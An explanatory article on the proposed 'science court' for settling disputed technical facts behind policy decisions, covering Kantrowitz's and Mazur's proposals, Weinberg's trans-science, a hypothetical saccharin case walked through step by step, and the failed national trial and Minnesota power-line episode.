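# Science courts: public hearings to settle disputed technical claims about risky technologies

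## What is a science court, and why was it proposed?

A science court is a public hearing at which scientists who disagree about the facts behind a public decision argue their claims before neutral judges, who are also scientists. The participants agree on the rules beforehand. The judges publish their findings but do not recommend policy, so elected or appointed officials still decide whether to license a reactor or ban a chemical. Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer who headed an industrial research laboratory, proposed the procedure in 1967. A presidential task force drew up detailed rules in 1976 and planned a national trial of the procedure, which never took place.

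The science court was meant to address public disagreement among experts, as in the American dispute over nuclear power. On 16 January 1975, forty scientists, sixteen of them Nobel laureates, took opposite sides in two public letters, as Physics Today's *The Federation of American Scientists raises its voice* (1975) reported. Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell, and 31 others wrote that the country had no reasonable alternative to more nuclear power. Eight scientists and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked President Ford to review his policy of speeding up construction. In August the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had the support of more than 2,000 scientists and engineers for a declaration calling for a drastic cut in reactor building, according to Witkin (1975), in *Three Harvard Scientists Lead Call to Stop Nuclear Reactors*. In November two engineering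 societies sent the President a petition supporting nuclear power, with thousands of signatures. His staff's notes, the Ford Presidential Library's *Talking Points for Presentation of Petition* (1975), list nuclear power among the resources that the country had to develop at once. Advertisements in the New York Times also listed hundreds of scientists on each side. The sociologist Allan Mazur, who later helped to design the science court, recalled in *The Science Court* (1993) that technical experts had come to seem to him about as reliable as psychiatrists testifying in a courtroom.

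Signatures do not help a reader judge how safe a reactor is, and the letters did not help much either, because the two groups hardly addressed the same points and both could have been right. Bethe's group argued that nuclear power was needed because other new sources of energy would contribute little before the end of the century, and that engineers would go on improving its safety. Nader's group argued that a sound design protects nobody if the builders cut corners or the operators grow careless, and that the industry had put more effort into building quickly than into building safely.

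### Kantrowitz's diagnosis and his remedy

Kantrowitz first put his idea to Congress and then published it in *Science* in 1967 as *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment*. The law professor Andrew Jurs explains in *Science Court* (2010) that Kantrowitz was worried about what he called mixed decisions, which depend partly on new science and partly on political or moral choices. Governments often have to make such decisions before the slow process of publication and criticism has produced a scientific consensus.

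The dispute over aerosol cans a few years later is a good example. Some scientists said that the propellant gases were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and that more skin cancer could follow. Other scientists challenged them. Regulators put off a ban while the National Academy of Sciences studied the matter. The Academy found a significant hazard but advised waiting two more years for further research, since it judged that the delay would do little harm. David Bazelon, chief judge of the federal appeals court that reviewed many such cases, declined to say whether that was right. He argued in Bazelon (1977), *Coping With Technology Through the Legal Process*, that waiting is also a decision with consequences. A little more ozone is lost, and the money for more studies could have retrained workers in the propellant plants. Even if every expert had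 agreed on the size of the risk, somebody would still have had to weigh certain economic losses now against probable harm to health later, a choice that measurement alone can't settle.

When a government faces a mixed decision, it usually appoints a committee of scientists. Kantrowitz thought such committees were unsuited to the task because their members often arrive with their minds made up and the public can do little to hold them to account. When a committee issues a consensus report, it is also hard to tell which statements rest on data and which on the members' preferences. Kantrowitz (1995) was still making this complaint decades later in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, where he responded to Vice President Al Gore's recommendation that federal agencies set up science advisory boards by asking whose values the boards would represent.

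His remedy in 1967 rested on three principles:

1. Scientists should examine the factual part of a mixed decision separately from the political and moral part.
2. The people who judge the facts should not be the people who argue for one side of them.
3. The judges should publish their findings, so that others can use them in later disputes and can criticise the judges.

The middle principle departs most from committee practice. Kantrowitz did not expect to find unbiased experts on a heated dispute, and his scheme did not need them. Experts committed to one side would take part openly as advocates, and other people would judge.

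The 1967 article stirred little debate. In 1975, Kantrowitz published *Controlling Technology Democratically* in *American Scientist*, repeating the three principles and adding cross-examination and a standing bench. Under cross-examination, each advocate could question the other side to expose weaknesses in its case. For the bench, he wanted a "group of distinguished people who will devote themselves to scientific judgment", whereas the earlier article had left room for a panel that would meet once and dissolve. In Jurs's view, these additions turned an improved advisory committee into a true court. Judges who sit regularly need less teaching in each new case, but a permanent bench also gave critics reason to fear an official body of scientists with a lasting say over what counts as fact.

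### Weinberg's unanswerable questions

Five years after the first of these articles, Alvin Weinberg, then the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, pointed out in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) that science cannot answer some questions of fact, even though scientists can state them in scientific language. He called these questions trans-scientific, a distinction that bears on everything a science court might try to do.

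His best example concerns radiation and mice. Experiments at high doses show that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate of spontaneous mutation in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems (0.15 roentgen) should raise the rate by half of one per cent. Standard-setting bodies had accepted a yearly dose of about that size for part of the public. But to test experimentally whether so small an effect exists, a laboratory would need about eight billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, or 195 million at 60 per cent. If the experimenters found no effect, they could only say that the dose was probably harmless, since no finite experiment can prove a complete absence of harm.

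Catastrophic reactor accidents raise a similar difficulty. Engineers estimate the chance of one by tracing how component failures could lead to disaster and combining the known failure rates of the parts. The estimate may be something like one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg imagined checking this by running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, but even if the estimate were right, one should expect only a single accident in that time, which is hardly enough to establish the rate. And nobody can show that the engineers have thought of every way a reactor might fail.

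Weinberg's term "trans-scientific" covers more than the moral and political side of an issue, which is how Jurs explains it. Weinberg did include value judgements, such as which branch of science deserves more money, and the behaviour of particular individuals, which he thought too variable to predict. But his mouse and reactor examples are questions of fact, and a hearing could exclude every moral consideration and still be unable to answer them.

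Weinberg also wanted adversary hearings, but for a different kind of question than Kantrowitz did. He saw three kinds of question in the debate over the planned supersonic airliner. Scientists could settle in their ordinary way whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer, and he thought they had. The evidence could not fully settle whether the aircraft's exhaust would thin the ozone layer, and a hearing might help there. Politics should decide whether to build the aircraft. He thought it was a mistake to put a plainly scientific question through a legal contest, because cross-examination tests a witness's honesty, while science depends on the witness's competence, which lawyers are poorly placed to judge.

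The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The judges in a science court are scientists, which partly answers the objection about lawyers. Weinberg counted as trans-scientific any question that research could not answer reasonably quickly and at proportionate expense. Many of the disputes that worried Kantrowitz are of this kind, because a decision is needed before the research is finished. A letter to the journal *Minerva* in reply, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, argued that Weinberg had failed to distinguish questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. The criticism is fair, and the distinction matters for a court because judges can say what research would help with a question that science cannot answer yet, but if science can never answer it, they can only say that no research will help.

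Weinberg and Kantrowitz still differed over disputes that an experiment could soon resolve. Small-scale tests in Idaho had raised doubts about the emergency cooling systems of reactors, and experts had severely challenged the tests. Weinberg wanted to let the specialists finish their work, because he feared that pronouncements at public licensing hearings would build up political pressure and force a bad decision before then. Kantrowitz proposed holding a science court hearing even while the argument was unfinished, and publishing what was known at that point.

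### Mazur's independent proposal

Mazur came to the same idea independently of Kantrowitz. In 1973 he published a comparison of the controversies over nuclear power and adding fluoride to drinking water. He found that the experts in both failed to address one another's arguments and used rhetorical devices that obscured the issue. He thought a calm analysis could clear up much of the confusion but would leave some points on which competent people might reasonably disagree.

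He therefore proposed that the disagreeing experts argue with each other before a panel of judges, who would need scientific competence but would not have to be specialists in the disputed field. He did not mind that a contest drives people to extremes, since extreme positions are easier to tell apart. The judges could conclude that one side was wrong, that both were, or that the two sides disagreed because the evidence was ambiguous in a way neither could resolve. In the last case, they would consider whether further research could reduce the ambiguity. Their report would be one part of the advice that officials received. If the judges found the evidence inconclusive, officials would have to act on that basis.

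Mazur had been corresponding with Bethe, who told him to contact Kantrowitz. Mazur then learned that Kantrowitz had come up with much the same idea several years earlier. By Mazur's account, their versions differed "more in fervor than substance", because Kantrowitz was always more confident that the procedure would work. In 1974 Mazur and his Syracuse colleague Henry Lambright circulated a plan to test the procedure before anyone built an institution around it. Kantrowitz incorporated Mazur's work into his own proposal and later had him appointed to the presidential task force.

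### What the two sides agree on beforehand

Before a science court hearing, the rival scientists agree on the procedure, how to choose the judges, and the wording of the disputed claims. People sometimes describe them as agreeing in advance on which theory is right, but judges are needed because the scientists disagree about that.

Wording the claim takes the most work. "Nuclear power is unsafe" cannot go before the judges, because nobody can tell what evidence would refute it and because "unsafe" already contains a view about how much risk is too much. In Mazur's example, judges may decide whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers in a population, but not whether that number is acceptable in exchange for electricity. Even a precisely worded claim may be impossible for the court to settle. By Weinberg's arithmetic, for example, nobody knows whether a dose of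 150 millirems raises the mutation rate in mice by half of one per cent.

The two sides need not agree on any facts beforehand, but the exchange may show that they agree on many. The 1976 task force asked them to list the relevant facts they both accepted as well as those they meant to contest, and Mazur considered this its most important addition to the earlier proposals. The judges' findings are provisional. Kantrowitz wrote of an "interim statement of the facts", good enough to act on while research continues, and he wanted it to record what scientists did not yet know. He worried that once officials had chosen a policy, its supporters would have an interest in treating the science as settled.

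### The reasons in its favour

The most obvious benefit is that weak claims are harder to defend when an informed opponent can question them, which cannot happen in a newspaper advertisement. Weinberg, who knew the government's reactor licensing hearings, observed that people argued more factually there than in ordinary politics because they faced each other, expected specific questions and followed rules that discouraged exaggeration. He also thought that such hearings pushed scientists to admit the limits of their knowledge. In the bitter dispute over low-level radiation, neither the critics John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin nor the nuclear scientists who opposed them had been quite willing to say that the question could not be resolved. These are one experienced participant's impressions, which make the benefit plausible but do not measure it.

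Another argument for a science court is that it gives experts authority only on the questions they have studied. Mazur argued in 1973 that this limit is needed because scientific judges have no special wisdom about how many cancers their society should accept. George Kistiakowsky, an emeritus professor of chemistry at Harvard who backed the declaration of August 1975, told the Harvard Crimson's Witkin that nuclear power "just isn't worth it" and that guarding the plants would lead to a national police force with overriding powers. He may have been right, but these views did not come from his expertise in chemistry. Similarly, the signers of the January 1975 letters included a mathematician in favour of nuclear power and a biologist against it.

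Politicians gain from the confusion as well. In 1975 Kantrowitz complained that they used science as a smokescreen for decisions they had made on other grounds. He later argued that an official who can both state the facts and choose the policy will be tempted to shade the facts until the policy seems to follow from values his audience already holds. The audience then never notices that it disagrees with him about values. If someone else states the facts, the official has to defend his policy as a choice based on values. As a judge, Bazelon reached a similar view. He urged agencies to state their factual findings and their value preferences separately, so that outside experts could check the findings and citizens could contest the preferences. But he asked this of existing agencies and saw no need for a new court to achieve it.

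Kantrowitz's most sweeping argument was that any scientist who addresses the public or lay officials on policy should be ready to answer questions in public from expert opponents as well as ordinary citizens. This rule would apply well beyond formal hearings. Under it, the signers of both letters of January 1975 would have had to answer their opponents publicly. Kantrowitz admitted that scientists and politicians would lose some of their freedom to present the facts however it suited them, and he blamed the resistance to his proposal on this loss.

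Kantrowitz was himself a party to the dispute. He signed Bethe's letter in favour of nuclear power, as did Weinberg. His 1995 essay was also clearly slanted. He argued that hopes lead people to try things and find out whether the hopes were justified, whereas fears lead to restrictions that often prevent the test, so untested fears accumulate. Most of his targets had raised alarms: Malthus on population, the report *Limits to Growth*, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, and Gore. These views help explain why opponents of a technology might be wary of an invitation from him. They do not make the procedure unfair, since the same rules bind both sides and an industry's promises can fail under questioning as easily as a critic's warnings.

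### Where the name came from

Kantrowitz called his proposal the Institution for Scientific Judgment, a name Mazur thought so cumbersome that it needed a nickname. The journalist Daniel Greenberg called it the "science court" on 15 February 1976, in what Mazur remembered as a snide article in the newsletter *Science & Government*. Two weeks later the New York Times used the term and printed a cartoon of laboratory instruments in judges' robes. Critics soon wrote of a supreme court of science.

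Kantrowitz never liked the name "science court", and nearly twenty years later he still attributed it to the media. Mazur thought it had done harm almost from the start because it called to mind the authorities of Galileo's day, who could dictate that the sun went round the earth, whereas he and Kantrowitz had wanted to make experts answer for their claims. The word "court" also suggests a verdict that binds the parties and closes the case, but a science court was meant to do neither. Still, the name attracted reporters and prompted a lively debate, and the founders soon accepted it. The task force's interim report, which Kantrowitz and Mazur had largely drafted, appeared in *Science* that August under the title *The Science Court Experiment*.

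## How would a case run, from first claim to final report?

The interim report filled four pages of *Science*, and its drafters meant it as a plan for a few experimental hearings. They sketched how to choose an issue, pay for the hearing and appoint the participants, and they expected to settle the details by trying them out. Field (2000), in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*, quotes them as having "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth", which in their view tends to change from year to year. They wanted to give officials a defensible technical basis for urgent decisions.

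In *The Proposed "Science Court"*, Martin (1977) judged Kantrowitz's model the best of several then on offer and illustrated it with an imagined case history. Martin, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gave a shorter example in a speech, *Can Government Deal with Science?* (1979). He asked whether saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes cancer in human beings and, if so, to what degree and under what circumstances. No science court ever heard that question, so the case that follows is hypothetical, and its claims, studies and figures are invented.

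### Choosing the issue and paying for the hearing

The task force wanted issues that the government already had to decide. This excludes disputes of purely scientific interest and means that someone is waiting for the result. Field thinks the procedure is better suited to general rules, such as whether to license a type of reactor, than to individual cases, such as whether a particular plant should run. Saccharin would meet both criteria, since officials have to decide whether to permit a food additive and their decision covers every product that contains it. In May 1976, three months before the interim report, the task force still had not chosen a first issue or set a timetable, according to Physics Today (1976).

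The task force proposed that the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research, cover the first case with a grant. With public funding, neither the makers of saccharin nor their critics would be paying the judges. But congressional auditors reported in GAO's *Improving the Scientific and Technical Information Available to the Environmental Protection Agency* (1979) that the Foundation later turned down several proposals to hold a science court because they were not designed to give statistically significant results. That standard was hard to meet, because it would take a long series of hearings to show that a science court produces better findings than a committee does. A single saccharin hearing could show only whether the steps work in practice. The auditors still thought the idea worth testing, and suggested that the test could also be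 run by the National Academy of Sciences, a university, or the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that had submitted one of the rejected proposals.

Martin worried about the expense. He thought such an elaborate procedure might suit only a small class of problems of great national importance, and he suggested that existing agencies adopt the main steps and trim them to fit their budgets. He understood that Kantrowitz had recently moved toward a similar view.

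### The case managers, the judges and the referee

The advocate for each side is called a case manager. The court would invite interested groups to submit proposals for arguing the case and then choose among them by "processes similar to those used in selecting contractors for other purposes", as Jurs quotes the interim report. In the saccharin case, an association of soft-drink makers might be chosen for one side and a consumer group with its own toxicologists for the other. Because the arrangement provides for only two sides, a scientist who believed that saccharin harms only people with an existing bladder disease would have to persuade one of the case managers to present that claim.

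At least three judges, appointed for that case only, would hear it, although Kantrowitz had asked for a standing bench a year earlier. The task force wanted established experts from fields adjacent to the disputed one, and it excluded anyone who was researching the disputed question or was biased towards one answer. Jurs explains that Kantrowitz chose neighbouring fields because their experts were less likely to have ready-made opinions. The rule would exclude anyone who had tested sweeteners on animals, but it might admit a statistician, a kidney specialist and a toxicologist who worked on pesticides. Scientific organisations would help find candidates, and the case managers could object to any they thought biased.

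In his summary of the scheme, Martin described the judges as people chosen for their learning "in the area" and their impartiality. These requirements conflict, because a judge whose own work is closer to saccharin needs less explanation from the case managers but is more likely to have made up her mind already.

A referee would preside. The task force suggested a scientist advised by a lawyer, so that scientists would keep full responsibility for the procedure. The referee would have no say on whether a rat experiment was sound, but could stop a case manager from asking a toxicologist whether she would let her own children drink diet cola. Field suspects that separating the referee from the judges caused confusion, because in an ordinary trial the judge keeps order. He thinks the scheme resembles arbitration more than a trial, since arbitration panels often meet for a single case and have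 a chair. The General Accounting Office, which studied the idea for Congress, described a different version, in which an administrative law judge, an official who conducts hearings inside government agencies, would sit with a panel of scientists. This hearing would fit more easily into an agency's existing routine, but the scientists would no longer control it.

### Turning the issue into statements of fact

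Each case manager then draws up a list of factual statements, and the judges check that none of them expresses a policy preference. If the consumer group's first draft began "Saccharin is too dangerous to sell," the judges would send it back, because "too dangerous", like "unsafe", is a value judgement.

The second draft is "Saccharin causes cancer." This contains no value judgement, but it is still of little use, because the two sides could argue about it indefinitely without discussing the same thing. The soft-drink makers would want to know in which species, at what dose, over how many years, and compared with whom. Once the consumer group has answered, its single sentence has become three:

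1. Rats that eat a diet of 5 per cent saccharin all their lives develop bladder tumours more often than rats that eat the same diet without it.
2. People who have used saccharin daily for ten years get bladder cancer more often than similar people who have not.
3. One saccharin-sweetened drink a day adds two in 10,000 to a person's lifetime risk of bladder cancer.

Each of these statements could be wrong, and it is clear what sort of evidence would count against it. The first could be right even if the other two are wrong. The claim that saccharin causes cancer could mean any of the three. An official needs to know which is meant, because a ban is much easier to defend if the second statement is true than if only the first is.

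Criticism from opponents can make a claim more precise, even when the two sides have been at odds for years. For example, Mazur refereed the opening stage of a science court at Syracuse University on whether the fields around high-voltage power lines harm health. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, two scientists who believed the lines were hazardous, gave him a list of their factual claims. He passed it to scientists on the other side, who objected that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote the list, and their opponents found it much improved, though they suggested further changes. Mazur stopped there because he was satisfied that the factual issues could be isolated. His trial covered one dispute and never reached a hearing, so it is evidence only about the wording of claims.

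Opponents can also demand too much precision. If the soft-drink makers kept asking for more detail, the second statement might shrink to a claim about left-handed men in one city, which would be testable but useless. The referee would have to notice when requests for precision were making the claim irrelevant.

### Acceptance, challenge and cross-examination

The case managers now exchange their lists, and each accepts or challenges every statement on the other's list. Suppose the soft-drink makers accept the first statement because several laboratories have obtained the same result with rats. The statement then goes into the final report without the judges having to consider it.

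The soft-drink makers challenge the second statement. Before anyone argues it in front of the judges, the two sides try to find a wording both can accept. The industry's scientists object that saccharin users might also smoke more, and smoking causes bladder cancer. The consumer group adds "after allowing for smoking", which removes that objection, but the sides still disagree about whether the statement is true. In Mazur's experience, disputes often shrank at this stage because some claims only needed to be made less extreme or more specific. In the power-line exchange, one side discovered that it had misunderstood what the other believed.

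Martin describes a proposal by Don Scroggin, a Washington attorney, to stop at this point, with what he called a conflict-clarifying conference. The parties would produce a joint paper listing the statements they agreed on. For the rest, each would explain in the same language why it could not agree. Nobody would rule on who was right, because Scroggin held that general agreement is the only acceptable definition of a scientific fact. The task force wanted a ruling, so under its procedure the second statement goes to a public hearing.

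At the hearing, the consumer group presents its evidence. The soft-drink makers ask how the researchers found the people in the comparison group, and whether cancer patients might remember their use of sweeteners differently from healthy people. The soft-drink makers then present the industry's own studies, and the consumer group asks whether those studies followed people long enough for a slow-growing cancer to appear.

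Under the interim report, each case manager would have the right to "cross-examine completely the positions taken by his adversary", but Field remarks that it is unclear exactly what this meant. Cross-examining a position might mean questioning the experts who support it, as in a trial, or sending the other side a list of objections to answer. Shortly before the interim report, the task force was still undecided between a written and an oral procedure, and Martin still allowed for either in 1979. Spoken questions favor people who think quickly, whereas an expert who replies in writing can first go back to the data. Martin cared less about the form than about making opponents "face each other" and explain in the same terms why they disagree. He thought a competent referee could prevent the bullying that sometimes goes with cross-examination in court.

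### The report and its three parts

The judges' report begins with the statements that nobody challenged. It goes on to the challenged statements, with the judges' finding on each, and then to the questions on which the evidence allows no finding. The judges may suggest research that would help with these last questions. The different versions of the saccharin claim would end up in different places:

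| Version of the claim | What happens to it | Where it goes in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Saccharin is too dangerous to sell. | The judges send it back as a value judgement. | Nowhere |
| Saccharin causes cancer. | The consumer group replaces it with more precise claims. | Nowhere |
| Rats on a diet of 5 per cent saccharin develop more bladder tumours. | The soft-drink makers accept it. | Unchallenged statements |
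| People who use saccharin daily for ten years get more bladder cancer, after allowing for smoking. | The soft-drink makers challenge it, and the judges hear the evidence. | Findings on challenged statements |
| One saccharin-sweetened drink a day adds two in 10,000 to the lifetime risk. | The soft-drink makers challenge it, and the evidence cannot settle it. | Questions without an answer, with suggested research |

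The first part of the report contains statements to which neither case manager objected. Some may still be wrong, because both sides may share a mistake, or a case manager may let a doubtful statement pass to save time for a more important one. The judges have not examined these statements, so an official should read them only as common ground between opponents, which is reassuring but not a scientific finding.

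In the second part, the judges can give a more qualified finding than yes or no. Suppose the studies of saccharin users were large enough to detect a 50 per cent increase in bladder cancer and found none. The judges could then reject the claim of an increase that large or larger, and add that the studies could not have detected a smaller one. Martin thought it essential that any such procedure state its uncertainty and, where possible, quantify it. An official who read only that the judges had rejected the consumer group's claim might wrongly conclude that saccharin was harmless.

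The claim about two in 10,000 is harder because someone calculated the number rather than observing it. Suppose that the diet of 5 per cent saccharin produced 20 extra tumours in every 100 rats, and that the saccharin in one drink a day makes up 0.005 per cent of a person's diet, a thousandth of the rats' share. If people respond as rats do and the effect is proportional to the share of saccharin in the diet, the drink causes a thousandth as many extra cases, or two per 10,000 people. But if saccharin causes no tumours below a certain dose, the drink may cause no extra cases.

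No one could check the answer by counting patients either. Suppose 200 people in every 10,000 get bladder cancer anyway. A study would then have to tell 202 cases from 200. For that gap to be even twice the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far such a difference varies by chance, the study would need nearly four million lifelong saccharin users and as many people who had never used it. Weinberg found the same difficulty with his mice. The judges would have little reason to recommend a larger survey, but they could recommend feeding rats several smaller doses, to see whether the effect shrinks in proportion, and studying whether the process that produces tumours in rats also occurs in people.

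Martin pointed out that a calculation of this kind can present a policy choice as fact. Scientists who build a mathematical model often have to assume a value for something they have not measured, and each such assumption is in effect a decision about how to act in the face of ignorance. He wanted the assumptions identified, along with their effect on the certainty of the answer. In the saccharin case, the two sides could do this by rewriting the claim: "If people respond as rats do, and if the effect is proportional to the share of saccharin in the diet, one drink a day adds two in 10,000 to the lifetime risk." The soft-drink makers could accept this without conceding either assumption. The conditional statement would go in the first part of the report, and the two assumptions would go in the third.

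Martin expected the separate findings to combine into an answer to the original question. The findings on saccharin would give a partial answer: it causes tumours in rats at a high dose and does not raise the rate of bladder cancer in people by half or more, but nobody knows whether it raises the rate slightly.

### What the judges may not say, and how far their findings bind

The judges are not allowed to recommend that officials ban saccharin, restrict it or leave it on sale, or to call a risk of two in 10,000 acceptable or unacceptable. They are most likely to break this rule without noticing in the third part of the report. A judge who finds that the evidence cannot settle whether one drink a day does harm may be tempted to add that people can therefore keep drinking it, or that they should stop. Martin insisted that what to do when the facts are missing is itself a policy question. The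 judges may describe what is missing, but officials have to decide who should bear the risk in the meantime.

The findings have no legal force. After the saccharin report, an official could ban the sweetener because of the rat studies or leave it on sale because of the human studies, and neither decision would contradict the judges. An official could also ignore the report. The General Accounting Office called the proposed body a way to "ventilate scientific disputes" during an agency's decision and stressed that it would not be a judicial court. The office still thought a formal hearing with cross-examination would give the agency a better record of the scientific evidence. If a soft-drink company later sued over a ban, its lawyers would have to explain away whatever its own scientists had conceded at the hearing.

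The findings are also provisional. Martin wrote that the law is good at giving final answers to particular disputes, whereas no scientific theory is ever finally verified. If a new study found excess bladder cancer among people who had used saccharin for thirty years, the judges' earlier finding about ten years of use would still accurately describe what scientists knew at the time, but it would no longer be a good guide for officials.

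### What the task force left open

The task force did not fix a standard of proof. Courts use several, which Field lists in rising order: preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and even certainty. A higher standard makes it harder to change whatever is now permitted. Suppose that the studies of saccharin users had been less clear, and that the judges thought it 70 per cent likely that saccharin raises the risk of bladder cancer. If a preponderance were enough, they would uphold the consumer group's claim. If they needed clear and convincing evidence, they would say that the group had failed to prove it, so the same evidence would produce the opposite headline. Judges could avoid much of this problem by publishing the 70 per cent and leaving officials to decide whether that is enough to act on. Martin's advice to quantify uncertainty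 amounts to this.

It is also unclear who could bring a case. Interested groups could apply to argue one side of an issue, but the task force gave them no right to put an issue before the court. If only the responsible agency can ask for a hearing, it can avoid having its facts examined by never asking. If anyone can, a company might demand hearings to delay regulation.

The plan set no time limits, which would tempt parties that gain from delay to prolong a case. The General Accounting Office observed that a polluting company pays far less for lawyers than for buying and running pollution control equipment, so it gains for as long as its lawyers can keep the matter open. The makers of saccharin would also gain from delay if sales continued during the hearing. Field recalls how badly a trial-like hearing can go even on a simple matter. Federal officials once took more than ten years, and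 filled over 7,700 pages of transcript, considering whether peanut butter should contain 87.5 or 90 per cent peanuts. A science court that took as long would be useless to an official with an urgent decision to make, and agencies often cannot wait. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency one year to publish certain guidelines on water pollution, for example, and an environmental group sued when the agency missed the deadline.

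Finally, the task force left open how a case manager could obtain unpublished data. This may be the most serious gap, because a questioner can cross-examine only on studies they know about. If a saccharin manufacturer had run its own feeding experiments and kept the results secret, the consumer group could not ask about them, and the judges would base their findings on the published studies alone. Martin mentions one possible remedy, a rule against withholding pertinent information. The National Coal Policy Project used this rule when it brought together environmentalists and people from the coal industry to look for solutions to the problems of coal use. The sponsors were pleased with the outcome, but Martin noted that the approach depends heavily on the participants' good will. Opponents in a science court would have less of it, and without legal powers the court could not force anyone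 to disclose data.

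## What happened when it was tried?

The science court had no power to make anyone take part or hand over data, and the lack of willing parties hurt it more than any lack of data. The planned national trial lost its backing in Washington within months. In Minnesota, a governor tried to convene a science court on a power line, but the two sides never agreed on what it should hear. Small versions did run in universities, where the opposing experts agreed on more than expected.

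### The national trial that never took place

Mazur considered Kantrowitz the best-connected entrepreneur he had ever known. Kantrowitz got the Ford administration to set up the task force in early 1976 and chaired it himself. He also got Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, to print the task force's interim report without peer review. The report included an invitation for readers to discuss the plan the following month in Leesburg, Virginia.

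About 250 scientists, engineers, lawyers, officials and reporters came to Leesburg that September for a meeting sponsored by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation. The anthropologist Margaret Mead was the proposal's best-known critic. Mazur watched her and Kantrowitz try to charm each other into changing their minds, and Mead eventually endorsed the trial.

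Jurs compared accounts of the meeting and found that they differed. Kantrowitz reported a general endorsement with notable exceptions. The journal *BioScience* also reported that opponents were clearly in the minority, but *Nature* described a "mélange of speculation" at which "nothing was really decided". In January 1977 the New York Times reported that 28 leaders had endorsed a test of the science court. Jurs counts them as 28 organisations, including the American Chemical Society and the American Physical Society, although the headline he cites refers to leaders. They endorsed only a test, so a scientist who expected the court to fail could honestly have signed. Mazur himself was undecided about whether a permanent court would be worth having.

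Funding also seemed likely, because Business Week reported that month that the National Science Foundation was preparing to accept bids to run a test. Both presidential candidates had endorsed the idea in principle during the 1976 campaign. Jimmy Carter, who won, saw a need for "objective evaluations of scientific evidence". But the plan faded soon after he took office, without any announcement.

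Mazur says the new White House had nothing against the science court but had other priorities. Kantrowitz was more suspicious, writing that politicians and their scientific advisers paid lip service to new procedures but were "unwilling to aid in creating an institution that might not be easy to control". This fits his older complaint that officials use science as a smokescreen, but he inferred the motive from their inaction, which could also mean they were busy. Nor does it explain why the Ford administration, which had as much to fear from an independent body, supported the plan, though perhaps supporting it was easier than carrying it out.

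The Foundation's demand for statistically significant results was also a practical obstacle. Suppose later research showed that committees were right in 60 per cent of disputes and science courts in 80 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an experimenter would have to send about 80 disputes to committees and another 80 to science courts. The task force had planned only a few hearings. An official who disliked the idea could have used the demand as a pretext for rejecting it, but even a supporter might have insisted on the same standard out of habit.

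The science court was still well enough known in 1980 that Ronald Reagan had to take a position on it as a candidate, and he endorsed public discussion of controversial science. Mazur later suggested that no other administration revived the plan because disputes over technology had come to look more orderly, so officials felt less need for a new institution. In the 1970s, challenges to technology had often come from maverick scientists and angry residents, and they looked chaotic. By 1993, environmental groups had become established Washington lobbies that worked with agencies and Congress, and reporters went to them for information. Mazur didn't think the disputes ended any better than before.

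### The Minnesota power line

The best-known attempt to convene a science court came from a state governor. In 1973 two electricity cooperatives announced a high-voltage line that would run 172 miles across western Minnesota. Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects* (November 1978), which also covers the science court, reports that federal agencies refused to let the line follow the interstate highways, where it would be "unsightly", and that state agencies ruled out wildlife areas. The utilities therefore proposed routes that ran diagonally across many farmers' fields.

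Paul Wellstone, a political scientist at Carleton College in Minnesota, told Studs Terkel on the Chicago radio station WFMT that a young farmer named Jim Nelson found out by accident in June 1974 that the power line would cross his land, and began to organise his neighbours in protest. The farmers first argued their case at government hearings and in the courts, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*. By November 1976 the mood was hostile. Minnesota Public Radio's half-hour documentary *Power Lines* (1976) opened with a speaker who promised not to point a gun at either a farmer or a surveyor.

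Rudy Perpich became governor the next month. After legislative hearings in early 1977, his staff decided the dispute came down to three issues. They thought the courts should decide whether the farmers were getting enough money for their land, and the legislature should decide whether the utilities had followed the law in choosing the route. That left the possible danger to health and safety, and in March Perpich publicly proposed a science court to settle it. Officials at the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation indicated that they would pay. A preliminary grant funded a mediator, who began negotiating with both sides.

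The utilities wanted what the governor wanted, a hearing limited to health and safety. The farmers wanted the hearing to cover more:

- whether the region needed the line at all
- whether it could take another route
- what it would do to farming
- the use of eminent domain, the legal power to take private land for a public purpose

They also wanted the governor to be the judge instead of a panel of scientists, presumably because voters can remove a governor who decides against them. But Kantrowitz wanted rulings on the facts kept separate from decisions about policy, and the governor would have made both. In the spring of 1978 Perpich rejected both of the farmers' requests, and no hearing took place.

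Wellstone and Barry Casper, who chaired Carleton's physics department, interviewed the protesting farmers and published their explanation in the *Hastings Center Report* in August 1978. They argued that the farmers mainly objected to giving up their land, without their consent, for a social need they doubted was real, and that health and safety had never been their main concern. The farmers thought the proposed hearing would deal with "only quite peripheral technical issues". Ronnie Brooks, the governor's special assistant, disagreed and told Physics Today that health and safety were "by far, the major issues voiced".

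Both accounts could be accurate, because people do not always voice what bothers them most. Casper and Wellstone pointed out that official procedures such as environmental impact statements had steered the farmers towards talking about health. A farmer could tell an official that the electric field might harm his family, but the procedure gave him no obvious place to say that nobody had asked him. Uncertain threats to health also helped recruit supporters. If this is right, the governor's staff relied on what people said at the hearings, and so designed a science court for the part of the dispute that mattered less to those people.

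Casper was not a neutral observer by then. In 1978 he ran for lieutenant governor in the Democratic primary alongside Alice Tripp, a farmer who had gone to jail for protesting against the line, and they won 20 per cent of the vote against Perpich and his running mate. This is some reason to discount his view of the governor's plan, but it does not show that he misreported the interviews. The farmers' demands also support his reading, since most of those demands had nothing to do with health.

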